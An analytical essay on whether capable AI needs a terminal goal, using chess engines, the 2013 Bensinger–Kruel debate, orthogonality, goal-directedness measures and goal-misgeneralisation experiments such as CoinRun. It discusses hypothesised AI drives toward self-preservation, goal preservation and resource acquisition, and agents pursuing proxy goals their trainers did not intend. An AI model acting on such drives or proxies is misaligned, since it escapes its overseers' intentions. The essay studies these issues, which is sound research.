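# Can a general system be capable without a terminal goal? Chess, competence across domains and the limits of the analogy

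## The question and the exchange it comes from

A chess program works towards one exactly defined goal, checkmate. Some people infer that the program is capable because it has a final goal, and that any other capable machine will need one too. This inference matters most for general systems, which are competent at many different tasks, including tasks nobody specifically built them for. If it is right, a general system cannot get far until somebody gives it a clear goal. If it is wrong, such a system might become capable with no final goal, or with one that its makers specified badly.

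The question comes from a September 2013 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, published a post there on 6 September titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the argument that followed, Alexander Kruel, a blogger who called himself a layman and commented as XiXiDu, asked how a chess computer could beat humans "without the terminal goal of achieving a checkmate". Bensinger replied that humans can win at chess without having that terminal goal, and that evolution did not design them for the game. He asked why the intelligence of a general superintelligence (a machine far above human ability at nearly everything) should generalise less easily than a human's.

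### Several goals at one chessboard

A terminal goal, also called a final goal, is an outcome that someone pursues for its own sake. Suppose a woman goes to a chess club because she enjoys the company. That enjoyment is, roughly, her terminal goal. Once she sits down she tries to win, and for two hours she may think about little else. Winning is an adopted goal, which she takes up when the game starts and drops when it ends. During the game she tries to get a rook onto an open file, where it is more useful. Getting it there is an instrumental goal, an outcome she pursues because it helps her reach another. The categories can overlap. If she also wants prize money, winning is both adopted and instrumental.

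A chess player who wanted to win for its own sake would have winning as a terminal goal. Bensinger's reply is compatible with such players existing, because it requires only that strong play is possible without that goal.

In machine learning, people also use the word "goal" for the training objective, which is the quantity that a learning process raises or lowers while it adjusts a system. If engineers let a chess network play against itself and adjust it so that it wins more often, winning is the training objective. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, learned from millions of games against a copy of itself, and *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes winning as its "human-defined objective". The objective belongs to the training process and to the people who set it up. The finished network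 need not contain anything that represents winning, just as someone who learned French for an exam need not think about the exam when she orders lunch in French.

These distinctions reveal a problem with Kruel's example. A program that only plays chess has no further end for winning to serve, so checkmate looks terminal by default. The example therefore can't show whether the program's competence depends on its goal being terminal, or whether having a goal during the game would be enough.

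### Kruel's argument in steps

Kruel did not set out his reasoning formally, but it comes apart into four claims:

1. To pick useful actions, and to judge whether a change to itself is an improvement, a system needs a criterion of success.
2. In chess, checkmate is that criterion.
3. Capability is therefore tied to a specific, coherent terminal goal.
4. A general system whose goal was incoherent, or too vague for it to tell success from failure, would therefore not work.

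Claude Shannon made the observation about chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in March 1949. He thought chess was an ideal problem to start with, partly because the permitted moves and the "ultimate goal (checkmate)" are both sharply defined. But he was recommending it as a convenient test case, and he was also interested in problems whose solutions are "not merely right or wrong" but range in quality from best to worst. He thought people might be satisfied with a machine that designed good filters, even if it didn't always find the best one. Such a machine needs a way to tell a better filter from a worse one, but not a final state, like checkmate, at which its work is finished.

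A sharply defined result also makes strength easy to measure. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent against them. Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable, so an engine's rating on the CCRL list, the engine ranking cited in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), is not on the same scale as a grandmaster's. Designers of chess machines had few chances to test them against strong human players and, as Regan recalls in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, had to forecast where the machines would stand on the human scale.

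The literal answer to Kruel's question is that a chess program can play for checkmate without a definition of checkmate, though it still needs something that does the same job. In *Computer says no*, a post on the chess site Lichess, an engine developer explains that an earlier version of the engine had no specific definition of mate. It scored losing the king as infinitely bad, which in theory should make it avoid mate at all costs. The developer's next point, about stalemate, is more awkward for Kruel. In a stalemate, the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, and the game is a draw. Unless the programmer writes that rule in, the engine will rate most stalemating positions highly because they restrict the opponent so much. Such an engine would presumably still play sensible chess and only occasionally throw away a won game by stalemating its opponent, so it would keep most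 of its competence despite the error in its goal.

Bensinger's reply disputes the third claim, that capability is tied to a terminal goal. The woman at the club is a counterexample, and so is anyone who plays to please a child or to pass the time on a train. The reply does not refute the first two claims, because the woman still needs to tell a won position from a lost one, and she uses checkmate to do so while she plays.

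The human case also does less damage to the fourth claim than it may seem to. Her goals in life may be vague and she still plays well, which counts against the idea that a vague final goal ruins performance everywhere. But her goal at the board is as precise as the program's, so her case doesn't show whether anyone can be good at a task when the goal of that task is vague. Kruel raised this kind of case when he contrasted chess with mathematics, where nobody has defined what winning would be. Bensinger answered the worry about vagueness differently. He defined a goal by the outcomes that a system tends to produce, so in his usage a vague or incoherent goal is hardly a goal at all.

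The second half of the reply, that evolution did not design humans for chess, raises the separate question of how far ability developed in one domain carries over to another. Kruel answered that biological evolution was only part of the explanation. Culture, education and incentives from other people, he wrote, had made humans able to win at chess and had also made them care about winning. This is a fair point about where adopted goals come from, but it weakens the claim from saying that a chess player must have winning as a final end to saying that something must have supplied the goal. Kruel then asked whether a self-improving machine would get the same steady instruction from its surroundings.

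### What was at stake

Behind the chess question lay a dispute about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Bensinger had written his post against a comforting line of thought: a machine clever enough to be a threat would be clever enough to know what its makers meant, so it would be enough to tell it to be friendly. He answered that knowing what people mean and aiming at it are different things. A superintelligence might understand human values better than humans do. Its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, could still refer to something else, because programmers would have written that rule into an early "seed" version that understood very little. (A later commenter objected that this assumes a hand-written utility function, which the large language models behind today's chatbots do not have.)

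Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described a powerful device with a bad specification in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, one of the essays that Bensinger's post follows up. The Outcome Pump is an imaginary machine that brings about a chosen future by resetting time whenever a different one occurs. It has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative value. So a burning beam falls on the user before they can press the button, and the pump meets its specification perfectly. The story is weak evidence about real machines because Yudkowsky stipulates the pump's power, and Kruel doubted that a machine could so easily be powerful without being well specified.

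Kruel's doubt centred on the tendencies known as "AI drives", which are to improve and protect oneself, preserve one's goals and acquire resources. He saw each as extra complexity that somebody would have to define and build in, which would be harder than making a machine win at a given activity without them. He suspected that Bensinger expected a chess-playing general AI, ignorant of checkmate, to improve itself by following aims such as modelling the world well, which no human had programmed and which would supposedly emerge from intelligence itself. Kruel thought this very unlikely, and compared it to an autonomous car that is intelligent enough never to wreck itself but somehow manages to run over as many people as possible.

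Bensinger thought the drives did not have to be designed separately. He argued that a complex pattern can follow from a simple assumption, and that few goals would require great reasoning ability without also requiring material resources. On this view, the drives are instrumental goals. An extra rook is useful to a chess player whether she wants to win or only to draw, so she doesn't need a separate desire for rooks. But the argument assumes a system that already pursues some end across many circumstances, so it cannot show that a capable system must have one.

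Richard Loosemore, whose arguments Bensinger's post had criticised, raised another objection in the same discussion, this one about competence across domains. Bensinger's side imagined a machine that behaves with gross incoherence in one domain, for instance by putting everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy, while it outwits humanity in all the others. Loosemore asked why anyone should expect that combination. He denied that he was saying a machine too dumb to understand friendliness is too dumb to be dangerous. Bensinger would answer that the machine's behaviour is not a failure of understanding, because it knows that people object. That answer works if a system's goal and its understanding are separate parts, but Loosemore's question is harder to dismiss if one process shapes both.

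The same disagreement came up elsewhere in the debate over ordinary software. One sceptic argued that a badly designed AI should just fail to be powerful, since a program designed to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational does not accidentally prove the Riemann hypothesis. The reply was that powerless failures are no cause for worry, and that a program designed to optimise the economy might still end up motivated to eliminate all humans. Each side picked an error that supports its case. A design mistake can destroy the ability, as a bug in the code that generates legal moves would ruin a chess engine, or it can leave the ability intact and direct it at the wrong result, like the missing stalemate rule.

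### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of Bensinger's position a name in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go together with nearly any final goal. Chess supplies a crude example. Take a program that searches through possible moves for the line with the best result, and reverse the scores for winning and losing. The same search now returns moves that lead towards its own king's defeat. (It may do this clumsily at first, since its rules of thumb about the value of pieces suit the old aim.)

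Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version and begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too unwieldy to use, since an agent cannot function if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong's narrower claim is that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity. This claim does not cover which agents people are likely to build.

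Armstrong regards the thesis as trivially true for a machine that consists of a planner and a separate utility function, since one could replace the function without changing the planner. Neural networks and humans have no such separable part, so for them his argument has to rely on how much someone must accept to deny the thesis. Anyone who rejects it must hold that for some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could exist, even if a highly motivated human society had a million years and huge resources to design one. Armstrong rightly calls this a strong claim. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that humans could build.

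The exception for unwieldy goals supports Kruel's position a little, because a goal that an agent cannot consult does cripple the agent. The exception does not cover goals that are clear, easy to check and wrong. An incoherent goal also does not always stop an agent from acting. Armstrong's example is the goal of disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", within classical logic. The task is impossible, but an intelligent agent could still work on it by looking for an inconsistency in classical logic, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

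The thesis cannot settle the question about the chess computer, because Armstrong assumes that the agents under discussion have goals and asks only which ones they could have. Someone who accepts the thesis could agree with Kruel that a capable system must have some terminal goal, or could think that a system might be highly capable without one.

Three questions therefore remain open. What is a goal, if checkmate can be one for a program that doesn't explicitly represent it? Does competence require a goal, and if so, must that goal be terminal, or is one adopted only for the length of a task enough? And is chess, with its fixed rules and exact definition of winning, a fair model of a system that has to handle every other kind of task?

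## What it means to say that a chess program has a goal

People who follow computer chess say that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, "wants to win." Whether this is true depends on which of at least four meanings of "goal" they have in mind.

People who say that a chess program has a goal may mean its training objective, which is a fact about the program's history. If engineers trained a network to win more games, winning was its training objective even if the finished network plays badly.

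A represented goal is one that the system encodes and uses to choose its actions. To find one in a chess program, somebody has to locate something inside the program that stands for winning and check that changing it changes the moves. The engine whose developer left out any definition of mate would pass a version of this test, because it contained an infinite penalty for losing the king.

A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system reliably brings about under varied conditions, whatever happens inside it, so we can identify one without examining the system's internals. Winning at chess is a behavioural goal of Stockfish, because it beats human opponents whatever opening they choose and however cautiously or wildly they play.

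Finally, someone may want an outcome for its own sake, which makes it a terminal goal. One way to distinguish a terminal goal from an instrumental one is to offer each without the other. The woman at the chess club would turn down a guaranteed win against an empty chair, because she came for the company. A similar test works on an engine during a game. When it can either take a queen or give checkmate, it gives checkmate, and it will sacrifice its own queen to do so. So within the game, material is a means to the end of checkmate. The comparison with the woman fails outside the game, because the engine never has to choose between winning and anything else.

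"Stockfish wants to win" is true if it means only that Stockfish reliably steers games towards wins. The stronger claim that Stockfish cares about winning, as a child who cries after losing does, is false or at least unsupported. Confusion starts when someone establishes the behavioural claim and then draws conclusions that depend on the stronger one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people often mix their terminal goals with their instrumental ones when they write reward functions for machines. A programmer who rewards a chess program for every captured piece does this, since captures matter only when they help the program win.

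### Predicting a machine by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained goals in terms of prediction, and one of his examples was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent can predict its moves by taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will act sensibly on that basis. The opponent then looks for the best move and expects the machine to play it. They could instead try to predict the move from the voltages in the computer's circuits (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming that it works as designed (the design stance), but neither is practical in the middle of a game. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) summarise the view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them to predict its behaviour.

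A chess program can be said to have a goal even if the goal isn't written down anywhere in the machine. Dennett reported a chess programmer's complaint that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because it described a real tendency in the program's play, and an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but no line of the program represented that goal.

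Bensinger defined a goal by the outcomes a system tends to produce, which is close to Dennett's view. He had in mind especially systems too complex for anyone to model easily as physical processes. Another commenter objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals too, so goals would have nothing to do with intelligence. Bensinger accepted that one could talk about earthquakes this way but thought it wasn't useful, because a physical explanation is just as simple and gives more information about the mechanism. Likewise, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing.

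Describing a process as having a goal is more useful when people can predict its outcome but not its steps. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A spectator who couldn't guess any of Kasparov's moves could still confidently predict that he would beat an amateur. The same is true of a chess engine but not of a volcano, whose effects nobody predicts by asking what it is trying to achieve.

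The commenter proposed two machines to show what the definition left out. Both paint things blue, and they behave identically until someone installs a button that would alter every human brain so that everything looks blue. The first machine presses the button and stops painting, while the second ignores it. Across many such changes, the first keeps finding whatever action makes the most things look blue to people, and the second keeps painting. The commenter was happy to say that the first machine had a goal, but had no idea whether the second did.

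Bensinger agreed with the commenter that a single terminal goal explained the button-presser's changes of method, but they disagreed about what kind of thing the goal was. The commenter thought it had to be a state inside the machine, and that the blue surroundings were only evidence of that state. Bensinger thought of it as shorthand for the machine's expected effects.

Suppose a weak chess engine plays only against a much stronger one and loses every game. If a system's goals are the outcomes it tends to produce, the engine's goal would seem to be losing, whereas if a goal is an internal state, the engine can have the goal of winning without ever achieving it. Bensinger partly addressed this problem when he later specified that he meant the effects a system tends to have when its influence is relatively large and direct. One would then judge the engine by its games against opponents it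 can beat.

The choice of definition also affects Kruel's worry about incoherent goals. The commenter's example was a machine whose goal is for everything to be painted red and also for everything to be painted blue. No such outcome can exist, so Bensinger didn't count this as a goal. But if goals are internal states, somebody could build a machine with that instruction, and Kruel's question about whether it would work is reasonable.

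### The argument that chess bots have no goals

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the idea that a chess bot is trying to win. It responds to "The Problem" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. The post points out that after training, the bot gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing, and that it doesn't know the boards it receives come from the same game. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the bot neither claims the win nor cheats in return. It doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or lure weak ones into mistakes, and it doesn't seek out more games to win more often.

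Some of these observations are weaker evidence against a goal than they seem. A program can steer towards a win without remembering the previous move, because the current position contains nearly everything it needs to choose the next one. If a program doesn't seek out more games, that is evidence only against a goal of winning *many* games. The woman at the club wants to win the game she is playing, even if she goes home straight afterwards.

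The main argument in the post is better than the list. Suppose one writes down every utility function that would make a program play as this one does on legal chess positions. There are a great many of them. They agree about chess, but they can disagree about everything else, and only a few would look like "trying to win" in the wider world. Training on legal positions gives no reason to end up with one of those few. If anything it works against them, because any part of the network that dealt with the real world would be wasted on chess. In the comments the author explains that a system is "goal-oriented" in their sense if its utility function has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes the bot's choice of moves very well. It predicts badly once the options include everything else that would help to win, so the author concludes that winning is not the bot's goal, or at least not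 plain winning. (A MIRI employee replied that chess systems are safe because they are not very general, and not because they lack goals.)

We can test this argument by changing the situation a little at a time, starting with an opening that is new to the engine. A program that had only memorised games would have no stored reply, but one that searches through possible moves will find reasonable replies, and we can still predict what it does by assuming that it is trying to win.

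An engine that starts the game without its queen may misjudge positions and will lose to a strong enough opponent, but it will still pursue whatever chances it has. LeelaQueenOdds is an engine that plays this way, and the *‘AI chess’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2025 piece by Järviniemi on the "adversarialness" of playing against it. An engine that far behind usually needs its opponent to make mistakes, so training it on such games would presumably favour setting traps. The post's remark that bots don't bait weaker players is probably true of bots trained in the usual way, but it need not be true of all chess programs.

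If someone swaps two of a chess program's pieces in the middle of a game and the program receives the new position as input, it plays on from there, even if the swap has ruined a winning attack. If someone moves only the wooden pieces and leaves the program's record alone, it keeps choosing moves for the old position. A person who was trying to win would protest in both cases. "Trying to win this game" therefore no longer predicts the program's behaviour, although "trying to win from whatever position it receives" still does when the program gets the new position.

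Finally, a chess engine does nothing if someone overturns the board. The author says that a chess bot's neglect of useful actions in the real world is not due to a lack of intelligence, but the bot also can't see or touch the board. A person playing chess by post can't stop someone from knocking over his opponent's pieces either, and nobody concludes that he doesn't want to win. He would at least object when he heard about it, whereas an ordinary engine would not, even if it were connected to a loudspeaker. The engine's inaction is therefore evidence against its wanting to win in the ordinary human sense, but not against its having a behavioural goal, which concerns only positions and moves.

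### An agent that ran past the coin

The post reasons about what would happen outside training conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this, using simple video games instead of chess. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually becomes more likely to act in ways that brought reward.

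In CoinRun, the best known of these games, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, a name that the researcher Rohin Shah proposed. It means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its trainers intended. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

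An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that with the coin moved, a standard agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for the baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the right-hand end or for the wall beside which the coin used to stand by making that wall permeable. Their agent had two learned parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how promising the current situation is. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor passed through the wall in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the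 coin, although they were trained on the same reward, and somebody who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

In another of their games, an agent in a maze earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It treated collecting keys, which had been a good means during training, as though it were an end.

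These results support the main argument of *Chess bots do not have goals*. Two goals that coincide throughout training can diverge later, and the reward does not determine which one the agent has learned. The results fit less well with the paper's further suggestion that a chess bot's behaviour outside its domain need not match any simple goal. In CoinRun, a simple goal did match the agent's behaviour, though it was not the intended one. But the tests stayed within the same game, so they resemble taking away the queen much more than overturning the board.

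The goal an agent learns also depends heavily on its training conditions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. A chess program's training never varies what happens away from the board, so nothing in it would lead the program to learn the goal "win in the real world" rather than one of the many alternatives.

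### Reward and what an agent pursues

The post's first point was that a chess bot gets no reward once training is over. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target", and if he is right, the missing reward is little evidence about whether the bot has a goal. In the kind of algorithm he had in mind, which includes the one Langosco and colleagues used, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but does not by itself create a desire for reward. Turner imagined a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training would strengthen its ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the training took place in a blue room, nobody would expect the robot to tidy up in order to see a blue wall, and Turner saw no better reason to expect it to tidy up for a reward number it never thought about.

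Turner proposed a test similar to moving the coin. A system counts as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The CoinRun agent shows no sign of being one, since it ran past the only source of reward in the level. Turner also answered the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. His counterexample was evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want food and friends.

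*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. His case is strongest for programs that play chess by searching ahead. A program's learned judgement might overvalue bishops, for example, but the search also reaches finished games, which it scores by their actual results. The more the program searches, the more these results correct its mistaken habits. Turner replied that such programs still rely heavily on learned judgement, which may have come to favour something that only correlated with winning. Gwern's argument is convincing for a program that could search without limit. Real programs stop early, and how much they then depend on learned judgement varies with the design.

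Turner has since said that reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. This reason doesn't apply to chess programs that learn only from games, since they aren't trained on text.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Dennett's criterion can be made into a number. MacDermott and colleagues do this with a measure that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One starts by guessing a utility function, for example one that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One then imagines a whole range of players who pursue it with different degrees of skill but behave as randomly as possible otherwise. The measure takes the imaginary player whose choices best predict what the real system does, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a task made up of successive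 decisions, the formula amounts to

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the behaviour of the real system, and π<sub>β</sub> is an imaginary player pursuing the utility function *U* with skill β. At each step *t* the system is in situation *s* and takes one of *n* possible actions, *a*. The expression in brackets is the advantage of the goal-based prediction over a random guess, and 𝔼 averages it over what the system does. When β is zero the imaginary player chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.

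*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction then gives that choice a probability of 80 per cent, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. So a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese still counts as somewhat goal-directed, and we would want to say the same of a weak chess player.

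The same arithmetic works for a single chess move. If only one of thirty legal moves wins, a player who always finds it scores log 30, about 3.4. If fifteen of them win, a player who always picks a winning move scores only 0.69, because a random mover would succeed half the time. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a small grid world. When they enlarged the goal region, the score of a perfect agent fell, since success had become weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. The score is also the same whether an agent pursues a goal or avoids it equally reliably. A mouse that always runs from the cheese gets 0.69 too, as would a chess program that always chose the one losing move out of two, because always choosing the wrong option out of two is as unlikely to be an accident as always choosing the right one.

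A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues bears directly on Kruel's question. If a professional plays only for prize money, and her moves affect the money only through the result of the game, then her moves will look at least as goal-directed towards the result as towards the money. They call such an intermediate aim a pseudo-terminal goal, because an observer can't distinguish it from a terminal one. So someone who studied only the moves of a strong game could not tell whether the player wanted to win for its own sake, needed the money, or was a machine, and could not infer from the strength of the play that the player's goal was terminal.

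The measure has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. Someone has to choose which outcomes to consider, and a careless choice gives absurd results. For example, if the outcomes are the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed. The score also applies only to the conditions tested. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end would behave the same way and get the same score. A researcher would have to think of moving the coin to tell them apart.

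Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They give the example of a mouse, which might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a player in a competitive game could be trying to win or to win by a certain margin. Under Dennett's criterion, several descriptions can be equally good as long as each predicts successfully in its own context.

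Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to choose the description, but the choice can often be tested. Go programs that learned only from wins and losses tend to give away territory when they are safely ahead, so "trying to win" describes them better than "trying to win by as much as possible", whoever is watching. Some of the variations that Rajcic and Søgaard list could be settled in the same way, by putting a different piece of cheese in the maze, but others never will be, because nobody can test every possible difference.

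Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal. The same goal can take very different physical forms in different systems, and a mouse might search for cheese while detecting only that something is yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about chess programs, because the small networks sorted data points and did not pursue anything through a series of actions. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that the failure may be due to the type of classifier they used. The result doesn't apply to an engine whose programmer hand-coded the score for checkmate, because anyone who can read the source code can find that score there.

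## Where winning enters a chess-playing machine

Stockfish scores checkmate at 32,000. A programmer quotes the relevant line of the Stockfish 8 source code in *Mate Score*, a computer-chess forum thread, and later versions have kept the number. The exact value doesn't matter as long as no ordinary position can score higher.

Other programs get information about winning differently. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned from the results of games against itself. Some networks learned to copy Stockfish's judgements, and others learned only to predict which move a human would play next. Programs of each kind can play decent chess, so comparing them helps show how much of the goal must be present during play.

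### Stockfish

Stockfish chooses its moves by search. Its FAQ explains the basic method, called minimax. The engine considers each of its moves and each of the opponent's replies, scores every resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. It then repeats the process one half-move (a move by one side) deeper.

Suppose White can move a rook or a bishop. After the rook move, Black has two replies, which leave White with a score of +0.5 or −0.3. After the bishop move, the possible scores are +0.2 and +0.1. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which makes the rook move worth −0.3 and the bishop move worth +0.1, so White moves the bishop.

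Checkmate is a very large score in this scheme. A side that will be mated in *n* half-moves gets −32,000 + *n*. Being mated in four half-moves scores −31,996, which is slightly better than −31,998 for being mated in two, so a losing engine delays mate as long as it can. For the winning side the signs reverse, and a mate three half-moves away scores higher than one five away.

An engine's search usually finds no mate. According to the FAQ, an engine must search nine half-moves deep to find a mate in five, and one that examined every move would get no deeper than about eight to ten. Stockfish gets much deeper by skipping more than 90 per cent of the moves, although this makes it miss some short mates that plain minimax would have found. In most positions its choice of move therefore depends on its evaluation, the score it gives a position where the game isn't over.

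*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this evaluation as it was in 2016, a weighted sum of features that people had thought of, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Version 16, from June 2023, dropped the hand-written evaluation for a neural network, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of about one extra pawn, and now it means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

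So Stockfish represents a goal in its score for mate, but that goal is specific to ordinary chess. In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that Stockfish can't play Horde because White has no king for Black to mate. They had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a related engine with the rules of such variants built in.

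The score for mate doesn't explain why Stockfish is good, though. The engine's lower skill levels weaken it by adding noise to its search. Mészáros and colleagues cite a rating of about 1350 to 1440 for level 0, which a decent club player would beat. At full strength, Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists. The two ratings aren't on the same scale, but the full-strength engine is far stronger with the same goal. Even if Kruel is right that a chess program needs a clear goal, having one doesn't guarantee strong play.

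### AlphaZero

AlphaZero began with random play and the rules of the game. Its network takes a position and produces two outputs: a list of probabilities **p**, one for each move, and a number *v*, which estimates the result. The actual result, *z*, is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. After the program has played games against itself, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, which Silver and colleagues call the loss:

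$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad estimates of the result. If *v* was 0.2 and the program won, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the program lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for such positions.

The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards **π**, which records how much the search favoured each move. Suppose the search favoured three moves in the proportions 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the network gave them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The term is then 0.89, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, regularisation, discourages large values in the network's adjustable numbers, θ, and *c* sets how strongly.

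The search runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step it favors moves that it has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high values so far. Moves that keep scoring well get more simulations, and in a match AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the position by the rules of chess instead of using the network's estimate. This is why Gwern said that reward can be the target of a program that searches.

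Winning therefore enters AlphaZero through *z* during training, and through *v* and the scores of finished games during play. The program maximises its expected result, which differs a little from trying to give mate. A certain draw and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing are both worth 0. A slow win is worth as much as a quick one, whereas Stockfish gives the quicker mate a higher score. The two programs therefore have slightly different goals, although people would say that both want to win.

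In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Removing the search shows how much of this strength depends on it. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered three forms of a 2020 version of AlphaZero in a tournament. The first played the move to which the network gave the highest probability. The second used the network to estimate the result after each legal move and played the move with the best estimate. The third was the normal program, with 400 simulations per move. The tournament also included the same three forms of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design.

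| Tournament Elo in Ruoss and colleagues | Most probable move | Move with the best estimated result | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search makes AlphaZero much stronger. The full program is rated 478 points above the version that only compares estimated results, so it should score about 94 per cent against it. A version of Leela that plays the most probable move uses no estimate of the result when it chooses, yet it is 300 points stronger than that version of AlphaZero. What a network has learned can therefore matter more than whether the program uses an estimate of winning to choose its move.

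### Networks that copy Stockfish's judgements

The main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed search altogether. They used 10 million human games from Lichess only as a source of positions. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves. Evaluating them one at a time would have taken about 24 years.

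The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. For any move, it predicts which of 128 bands between 0 and 100 per cent Stockfish's estimate would fall into. It does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. It has no procedure for searching through sequences of moves.

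This network reached grandmaster level, with a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess. It can't have done so by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches one that is absent from the training data. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of whose starting positions had appeared in that data.

Its rating against bots, however, was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while bots make the network finish the game. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The claim of grandmaster strength therefore holds only for fast games against people.

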